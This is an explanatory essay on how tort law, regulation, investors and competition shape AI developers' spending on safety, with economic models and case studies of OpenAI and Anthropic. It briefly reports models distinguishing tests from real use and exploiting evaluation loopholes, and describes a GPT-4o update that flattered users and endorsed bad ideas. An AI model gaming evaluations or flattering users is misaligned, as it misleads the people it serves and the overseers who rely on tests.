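# Accountability of AI developers when commercial incentives conflict with safety

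## Who answers to whom for AI harm

An AI developer is accountable when it has to explain its decisions to someone who can impose consequences for them. A developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, often businesses that build it into their own products. Injured people can sue a developer, governments can investigate and fine it, and investors who fund its models can withhold money or vote out its directors. These groups can want different things when a safety measure delays a release or reduces revenue. A delay may spare users an injury, but it lowers the return to shareholders, at least for a while.

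### One accident and the people around it

The following case is invented. A home-improvement retailer pays a developer for access to its model and builds a chatbot that advises customers on cleaning and repairs. One customer spends forty minutes asking the chatbot about mould in her bathroom. Late in the conversation, it recommends using two cleaning products together, and the mixture gives off a toxic gas that puts her in hospital for a week. Her neighbour, who has never used the chatbot, breathes the gas through a shared ventilation shaft and is also hospitalised.

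Months earlier, the developer's testers had found that the model gave dangerous advice about household chemicals more often in long conversations, and had asked for three more weeks to fix it. Managers kept the release date because a rival had just cut its prices, and sent business customers a written warning and an optional safety filter. Lawyers and engineers would call the retailer the deploying business, meaning the company that builds a developer's model into its own product or service. The retailer tried the filter but switched it off because it blocked harmless questions about bleach and sales had dipped.

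| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its testers' finding about long conversations | Training, testing, the release date, whether the filter was optional | A fee for every conversation |
| Deploying business (the retailer) | The developer's written warning | The chatbot's instructions, the filter, the warnings on screen | Sales, and a smaller telephone staff |
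| User (the customer) | What the screen showed and what the bottles' labels said | Whether to follow the advice | A quick, free answer |
| Bystander (the neighbour) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Investors in the developer | What the developer told them | Their money and their votes | A share of any profit |
| The retailer's insurer | The retailer's answers on an application form | The price and terms of cover | Premiums |
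| Regulator | Nothing, until someone complained | Power to demand documents and seek penalties | No money of its own; it acts for the public |

The customer could at least have shopped elsewhere, but the neighbour had no dealings with either company, so no price or contract made them take her interests into account. Economists call her injury an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides.

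### Responsibility, liability and accountability

People use "responsibility", "liability" and "accountability" interchangeably, but the differences matter here. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, distinguishes them roughly as follows. Responsibility can refer simply to the causal link between an actor and an outcome, inside or outside the law. Liability concerns the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. Accountability is the expectation that an organisation will make its systems work properly and be able to show how it did so.

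The managers who kept the release date bear some responsibility for the gas in the bathroom, and so does whoever switched off the filter. A company is liable only if it has a legal duty to pay for the harm or otherwise remedy it, and the rules may let one of the two companies off entirely. A company can bear a good deal of responsibility without being liable, for instance because the customer cannot prove how the advice came about.

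The most useful definition of accountability comes from political science. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), but the definition fits companies well enough. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, even if none follow. A developer's blog post regretting an accident doesn't meet this definition, because the developer chose what to put in it and nobody could press for more. Publishing test results would not be enough either. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, because a forum needs information before it can judge.

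Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider struggles to work out whom to hold to account. Courts often avoid this problem by treating the organisation as a single actor, so the customer does not have to identify the manager who refused the three weeks. She still has to choose between two organisations, however. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes grading responsibility along the chain of production. In its example, a chatbot fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and local gun stores. The paper shifts responsibility from the model's developer toward the designer of the chat interface, who had cut the memory between turns and released the product without safeguards. The retailer's decision about the filter looks similar, but in the customer's case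 the developer knew of the specific weakness and shipped the model anyway, so a fair grading would leave it with a substantial share of the responsibility.

Blame may be the wrong basis for deciding who pays. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies could try to escape a blame-based rule by citing the AI system's autonomy. Its more pragmatic alternative is to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the bathroom case, that test would place most of the responsibility on the two companies and hardly any on the customer.

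### What injured people can claim

An AI developer answers to consumers, regulators and investors, each through different legal mechanisms. In *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, similarly lists liability, regulatory enforcement and market initiatives as structures that can hold AI companies to account.

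Liability to consumers depends partly on contracts. The customer probably clicked through terms of service that limit what the retailer will pay, and the retailer's agreement with the developer may settle which of them bears the cost of a lawsuit. The rest is governed by tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury, which in the United States are mostly state law and made largely by judges. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. A contract can sometimes limit that duty but does not create it, so the neighbour can sue as well, and terms she never saw are unlikely to stop her.

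Her most likely claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that makes the careless party liable for the resulting harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a claimant must ordinarily prove:

- the defendant owed her a duty;
- the defendant breached it;
- she suffered an injury that the law recognises;
- the breach caused the injury, both in the sense that the injury would not otherwise have happened and in the sense that the connection was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated it.

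The testers' request for three more weeks would be strong evidence of breach and of what the developer could foresee. Causation would be harder to prove. The developer would blame the missing filter, and the retailer would reply that a sound model should not have needed one. Gas poisoning is clearly an injury, but courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, so a customer led by the chatbot into a ruinous investment would start with a weaker claim.

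Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. In a case about a chatbot's advice, the dispute is then over whether the advice comes from a "product" and what would make that product defective.

The choice between strict liability and negligence affects how much a company spends on safety. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) defines the best outcome for society as the lowest value of x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Suppose the filter costs the retailer $200,000 a year in fees and lost sales, and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 10% to 2%. The total expected cost is $500,000 a year without the filter,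 all of it harm, and $300,000 with it, of which $100,000 is harm. Under strict liability the retailer pays the whole total, so it runs the filter. Under negligence it also runs the filter if courts treat the filter as reasonable care, because it then spends $200,000 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

A careful company pays the remaining $100,000 under strict liability, but victims bear it under negligence. Shavell concludes that negligence gives companies too little reason to limit the scale of a risky activity, here the number of conversations the chatbot holds. Under negligence, a court must also determine what the filter cost and how well it worked, whereas under strict liability it need only measure the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan makes a serious case for negligence as the main basis for claims over general-purpose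 models, arguing in part that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. A developer that paid for every harm but collected only part of the benefit might hold back models that would do more good than damage.

Before a jury hears any of this, the developer will probably file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early because the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Laizure's *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?* explains the North Carolina version, in which the judge looks only at the complaint, treats its allegations as true, and decides whether they would support a claim under some legal theory. Federal courts apply a somewhat different standard. A customer who survives the motion must still prove the allegations, since an allegation, in the words of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Glossary of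 Terms*, "is only an allegation until it is proven". Surviving still matters because the two sides then normally exchange evidence, and the developer may have to hand over the testers' request.

### What regulators and investors can demand

Regulators enforce statutes on the public's behalf. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, might use a consumer-protection statute to demand the developer's test records and then sue for penalties. Those penalties often go to the state, so the customer may still need her own lawsuit to cover her hospital bill. But a regulator can sometimes act before anyone is injured. If the retailer had advertised the chatbot as "safety-checked" after switching off the filter, the advertisement alone might have broken the law.

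Investors, unlike courts, are principals in Bovens's terms, meaning that they have delegated a task to the company and want an account of it. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that would matter to a reasonable buyer, and private investors usually bargain for information before they invest. Directors also owe the company a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act loyally in its interest. In an ordinary corporation this mostly means serving shareholders' interests, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against a stated public purpose. Neither the customer nor the neighbour can normally enforce the directors' duty.

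An organisation that answers to several forums with different criteria faces what Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". In the case of the testers' three weeks, the customer and her neighbour would have wanted the delay, while a shareholder planning to sell within the year might well have opposed it. A shareholder with a longer horizon might have supported or opposed it, because lawsuits come out of the company's funds and retailers may abandon a model that poisons their customers, so delay is sometimes in the company's commercial interest. Investors would also like a frank account of the finding, but the developer's lawyers know that the customer's lawyers will read whatever the company tells investors.

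Loyalty to shareholders does not entitle directors to break the law for profit, so a clear statute would have settled whether to accept the three-week delay. No statute covered the delay in this hypothetical case, so the managers were free to weigh it against a rival's prices.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Such a statute would apply before harm occurs. It might require a developer to run certain tests, report the results to an agency, or obtain approval before release, and a developer that skipped the tests would be in breach even if nobody got hurt. Damages and many penalties apply after harm, though the distinction is not sharp, since a company that expects to pay damages will take precautions in advance.

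Most existing precautions are voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are a developer's own rules for managing risks as its models grow more capable. A few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of the most capable models "anemic" for now and concludes that tort law will largely govern them until that changes.

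How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits the bathroom accident fairly well. The developer knows its model better than any agency does, it can afford two hospital bills, and the courts aren't needed until someone gets hurt. A lawsuit is less certain, because the customer may never learn that the testers had found the problem. If the same model helped someone cause thousands of deaths, the developer could not pay for the harm, so the threat of damages would be a much weaker deterrent. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*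 (Shavell, 1984), neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack information and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally better.

Writers on AI disagree about whether to focus on preventing harm or on responding to it after release. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that because competition pushes developers to release models and improve them in public use, resources should move from prevention toward a strong duty of care after release, with quick and adequate compensation for people who are harmed. Ramakrishnan argues the other way. The testers' request is the best evidence the customer has, and it exists only because the developer went looking for the problem. A developer that fears lawsuits has a motive to look less hard or write less down, yet the public depends on developers to discover these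 risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly.

For harms like the customer's, prompt compensation may be good enough. It is inadequate for harms that no company could pay for, and the case for compulsory testing is stronger there. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could run every test a statute required and still miss a dangerous capability before release.

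## How the need for a return affects spending on safety

Training and running a large AI model takes a lot of computing power ("compute"). Developers pay for much of it with investors' money, years before they know what customers will spend. The investors expect a return, which affects safety work through ordinary business decisions. The 2026 finances of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show how large the sums are.

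### From investors' money to testers' time

Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's commentary on the registration document, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the total raised so far at $141 billion, of which the company still had $131 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion at its listing, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027. Those valuations are about 21 and 31 times the companies' respective annual revenues at their third-quarter pace. They make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, so a slow quarter can hurt even a developer that has plenty of cash.

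Much of the money goes into long contracts for compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and that some payments run to 2045. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The actual payments will be less even, but if Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion in equal instalments over twenty years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its current annual revenue.

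OpenAI's figures are plans, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's signed commitments, and reports of them differ. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives $750 billion by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation to investors that gave $856 billion and projected that the company would burn through $278 billion in cash.

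Revenue has to grow to meet these bills. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than its multi-year deals, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

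A developer can raise revenue by releasing better models sooner or by getting people to use the existing ones more. OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described advertising as a last resort. Advertising generally brings in more money when people use a product more, so the company has a reason to encourage long conversations. In the bathroom case, the model became dangerous during long conversations. A stock market listing may add to the pressure. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, predicts that public shareholders will want predictable growth and profit, and that this will affect how Anthropic prices its products and which ones it prioritizes.

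Safety teams then compete with the rest of the company for time and chips. Some tests need a finished model, so they fall in the last weeks before release, when each extra day delays revenue. They also use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or train the next model. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute suggests it had little capacity to spare in the third quarter. To run an extra hour of tests, the company would have had to buy more compute at the higher price or give up some sales.

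The need for a return does not force a developer to cut corners on safety. Anthropic ended September with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could have afforded a delay of several weeks many times over. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses to investors that its duties extend to people its conduct affects. The pressure comes from the effect of a delay on the company's growth and its position against rivals.

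### What a delay costs the company and what it saves everyone else

An externality such as the neighbour's injury makes a decision cost the company less than it costs society. In an illustrative case, a developer that earns $17 billion a quarter is considering a six-week delay to fix a safety problem. It earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks and expects the delay to cost it 5% of that, or $0.39 billion. The fix would cut the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm from 3% to 2%, which would save society $1 billion on average.

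For society the delay is a bargain. But suppose the developer expects to bear only 10% of the harm, through damages, fines and lost customers. Its own expected saving is then $0.1 billion, which is less than $0.39 billion, so it releases the model on time. In symbols, the developer waits only if

s × Δp × H > C

where s is the share of the harm it expects to bear, Δp the reduction in the chance of an accident, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the delay. With these numbers, s has to be more than about 39%. Shavell's formula for the social optimum, x + p(x)h, counts the whole harm, whereas this developer in effect minimises x + s·p(x)h and chooses too little care.

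The result depends heavily on the fix cutting the risk by one percentage point. If it cut the risk by only 0.3 points, society would save $0.3 billion, and the delay would not be worth its cost even to a developer that paid for all the harm. The $0.39 billion is also only a rough guide to what society loses. Customers who go without the new model lose its benefits, which may be worth more than they would have paid. But sales that move to a rival are a loss to the developer and hardly to anyone else.

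A finance department can estimate the lost sales fairly well, but nobody can measure the one percentage point with any confidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments: models improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed. Managers who compare a reliable sales forecast with a disputed risk estimate can easily discount the risk, particularly when most of the harm would fall on other people.

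Measures that hold a developer to account can be seen as ways of raising s. Damages and fines raise it directly, at least when victims can win in court and the company can pay. Customers who leave after an accident also raise it directly.

### One supplier and several competing businesses

Most real cases involve more than one company. In the bathroom case, the retailer would hear the first complaints, and the developer might hear of them only when the retailer threatened to cancel its contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this as a game between one supplier of an AI model and several competing firms that build it into their products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Accidents cost the firms money, through penalties or damage to their reputations, but cost the supplier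 nothing directly.

The game has four steps:

1. The supplier chooses how much safety training to do, n, measured in data points.
2. The supplier bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training of its own to add, k.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backwards. Each firm's cost per unit sold is

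c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where the constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much a lack of safety training adds to costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general data help a firm less than data about its own customers.

A firm keeps adding training until the next data point costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of a data point and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, the firm aims for a total of

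k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and adds whatever the supplier has not already provided, so k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ). For example, if β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, the target is 100. A supplier that trains on 400 data points, with ρ at one half, contributes the equivalent of 20, and each firm adds the other 80. If the penalty b quadrupled, the target would double.

The supplier pays for its own safety training, but the benefit goes to all m firms, and it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a flat fee on top of the cost of running the model. As long as the firms are still adding training themselves, the supplier chooses

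n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where λ_p is its price per data point and φ is its bargaining power, from 0 to 1. The level that would maximise the whole industry's profit is the same expression without φ. If φ and ρ are both one half, the supplier does only a quarter of the safety training that would suit the industry. Charging a marked-up price per token, the small units of text that models process, makes the shortfall larger, because it raises the firms' cost on every sale and they use the model less. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but each bargains alone.

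This shortfall's effect on safety depends on how the firms respond. If they do the remaining work to reach their own target, the product ends up just as safe, but money is wasted because each firm pays separately for work the supplier could have done once. If the supplier does so much that the firms add nothing, its choice alone determines how safe the product is, and a supplier with little bargaining power may leave it less safe than the industry would like.

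Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the firm but not the industry as a whole, so each firm spends more on safety than the firms would choose together. With four firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where values close to 1 mean the products are almost interchangeable), each firm's profit responds twice as strongly to its costs as it would if the firms coordinated. With β at 1, each firm's safety target is then about 41% higher than it would be under coordination.

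This result compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, so it does not show that competition makes AI safer in general. Adding competitors shrinks each firm's profits, and in the model it also lowers each firm's safety target. Tsoy's main measures of success also leave out the harm accidents do to consumers, except where it becomes a cost to the firms. A retailer could therefore spend more on safety than is best for its industry and still spend too little to protect the customer and her neighbour.

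Tsoy then considers what a regulator could do.

| Intervention | Effect on safety training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the finished product | No effect if firms already meet it; otherwise they rise to the minimum, and the supplier does at least as much as before | Firms may stop using the model if the minimum is too strict |
| Minimum for the supplier, which an auditor checks | The supplier rises to the minimum; firms may do less, but the total does not fall | A strict minimum may drive the supplier out of the market |
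| Higher fines for accidents | The total rises, because b is higher | Profits fall, and businesses may adopt AI more slowly |
| Subsidies for safety training | The total rises if the subsidy goes to the firms while they still add training, or to the supplier once they have stopped | Taxpayers' money |

A moderate minimum safety requirement for the developer raises the industry's profit whenever the firms it supplies are still adding their own safety training, because the developer can do the work once for all of them. But the formulas also imply that total safety does not change until the developer's contribution exceeds the firms' own target. A regulator that audited only the developer could therefore see a large increase in the developer's safety spending even though the product that reaches the public is no safer.

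These results depend on the model's assumptions. Tsoy contrasts them with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one supplier and one firm, and in which a weak safety rule can reduce spending on safety. Tsoy's model assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and it covers modest errors such as toxic or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Its main version has only one supplier, so no developer has to worry that another will release first.

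### When a rival may release first

A second illustrative example includes that worry. Two developers each earn $17 billion a quarter, and each has a new model ready with the safety problem described earlier. Each expects to bear half of any harm its own model causes. On its own, either developer would wait, because the delay would save it $0.5 billion in expected harm and cost it $0.39 billion.

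If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and each loses only $0.1 billion because some purchases come later. If one waits alone, it loses the $0.39 billion during the delay and another $1.36 billion over the following year, because 2% of its business stays with the rival. The rival gains the full $1.75 billion that the waiting developer loses. The table shows each developer's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with both releasing immediately.

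| | Second developer waits | Second developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | Each gains 0.4 | First loses 1.25, second gains 1.75 |
| First developer releases | First gains 1.75, second loses 1.25 | Neither gains nor loses |

The first developer does better by releasing, whatever the second does. If the second waits, releasing brings in $1.75 billion instead of $0.4 billion, and if the second releases, waiting costs $1.25 billion. The second developer reasons the same way, so both release, although both would be better off if they both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever the private saving from waiting is larger than the cost of waiting together but smaller than the business a developer loses by waiting alone.

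Liability does not solve the problem here. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused would save $1 billion by waiting, which is less than the $1.75 billion in business it would lose. The developer counts that loss in full, even though it is mostly a transfer to the rival. A rule that made both developers wait would work, because neither could then release alone. An agreement between them might also work, if competition law allowed it and each could check that the other was complying.

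Anthropic appears to see its own situation similarly. On Mowshowitz's reading of its share registration, the company would accept evaluators working inside it whatever its rivals did, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI. The registration shows what Anthropic wanted investors to expect, but because it was written to sell shares, it is not the best evidence of the company's private willingness to wait.

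A developer's loss from coming second is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that compared less well with its rivals' in practical use, and The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, price cuts and tools for automating work. This suggests that some business customers switch developers quickly. Yet both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, so the one that had fallen behind was still winning a lot of business. In a market growing that fast, a developer that releases late may lose some growth but few existing customers.

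Anthropic's net revenue retention suggests that the loss could last. This figure compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, and it was about 900%, so a customer that chooses a rival during a six-week delay might have been spending nine times as much a year later. Part of that increase reflects the boom in AI generally, and a customer can use two suppliers, so the 2% in the example could be too high or too low.

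### When customers pay for safety

Customers can also make safety profitable. A large business can test a model before signing, insist on contractual guarantees and leave if the model embarrasses it. Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each brought in over $1 million in the past year, and about 250 that brought in over $10 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that businesses now accounted for most of its revenue too.

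Tsoy's model formalizes this argument. In it, the supplier does some safety training even though accidents cost it nothing directly, because the firms it supplies will pay more for a safer model. The argument also applies to the whole industry, because misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Forrester says business customers care about trust and cost, but it expects their wishes to conflict with those of Anthropic's new shareholders.

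Anthropic has told investors that damage to its reputation could reduce its sales. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra contractual protection. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The warning supports a general link between reputation and revenue, but it complicates the claim that the market rewards safety, because a restriction on use put revenue at risk rather than an accident. It is also a forecast, so it does not show how much business a developer loses after a real safety failure.

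The delay example shows roughly how large such losses would have to be. If a $100 billion accident also cut the developer's sales by 10% for a year, the developer would lose $6.8 billion. That would raise the share of the harm it bears from 10% to about 17%, still far below 39%. To reach 39% through lost sales alone, it would have to lose $39 billion, or about seven months' revenue.

The result is very different for small accidents. If a fault that did $50 million of harm attracted the same publicity and drove away the same 10% of sales, the developer would lose more than a hundred times the value of the harm. It would have a strong reason to prevent the fault, and might be more cautious than the harm alone would justify. The case for relying on commercial incentives is therefore strong when customers notice the fault, as with bad advice about bleach. It is much weaker for rare disasters,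 because customers cannot test for them before signing a contract and most of the victims would not be customers.

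## What companies have done when safety cost time or revenue

Developers have had to choose between safety and speed several times since 2024, over anything from a week of testing to a whole generation of models. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies, reporters with unnamed sources, or people who are suing. All of them have reasons to present events in their own way, so it matters who gave each account.

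### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT allege that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to beat Google. They allege that this cut planned safety testing from months to one week, and that he overruled staff who asked for more time. Plaintiffs in several later lawsuits make similar allegations about the one-week testing period.

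A year before that lawsuit, the Washington Post investigation *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) had already reported part of the story. Employees felt pressed to finish a new set of tests by the launch date, and OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule had been tight but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI had also announced at launch that more than 70 outside experts, in fields including social psychology, had tested the model for weaknesses.

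The two sides therefore largely agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. A longer period of the same testing might not have helped the families. The tests in the Post's story concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the lawsuits concern how the model responded to vulnerable people over weeks of intimate conversation. Another month of tests on cyberattacks would probably have revealed little about that. It matters more whether OpenAI skipped tests of long emotional conversations or never planned any, and the legal claims over GPT-4o depend partly on the answer.

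With a delay, OpenAI would have lost its head start on Google and the resulting publicity. The loss is hard to estimate in dollars, but everyone at the company could foresee it, while the harm the families describe was still speculative in May 2024.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its account of how this happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), is unusually detailed.

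Developers refine a model by scoring its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. OpenAI's score combined several signals, and one update added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. Investigating those concerns before the launch would have been a small safety step, but it would have delayed a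 version that customers appeared to prefer.

OpenAI presents this as an error of judgement, but a company that trains its model on thumbs-up ratings is training it on something close to what keeps people subscribing. The episode also complicates the argument that customers will reward safety whenever they can notice a fault, because people in the trial noticed the change but found it pleasant. Public ridicule then forced a correction within days, much faster than any court or regulator could have acted. OpenAI said it would in future block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials went well.

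### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle such decisions before a launch date is at stake. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules: if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause development and release until it did. On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

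Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the post that announced the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
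- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade them and other developers to act.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible".

The first reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter in an interview with TIME. He questioned the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported, and said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according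 to Futurism. A company that cared only about revenue would reach the same conclusion, so readers cannot tell from this argument whether safety or revenue prevailed.

The old commitment was also weaker than it looked because it had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic therefore used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or it has a clear lead.

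The current version lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour triggers a commitment. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
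| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic would lose the least by waiting in these situations, because either it is far ahead or everyone is being careful. For a close race like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

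Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold when admitting it would be expensive. The company now publishes a list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. But a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took a danger seriously, and a report conceding that the risk is too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Many outsiders regarded the rewrite as a broken promise, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

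By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the levels at which the required safeguards would have become very hard to provide. This supports its claim to have acted openly, but it also means that the old commitment lapsed just as it was about to constrain the business.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

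The condition about overall risk is less demanding than it sounds. If a rival's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same may add little risk, and later ones even less. Each developer could honestly meet the condition while the industry's standards fell to those of its least careful member. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met all four conditions.

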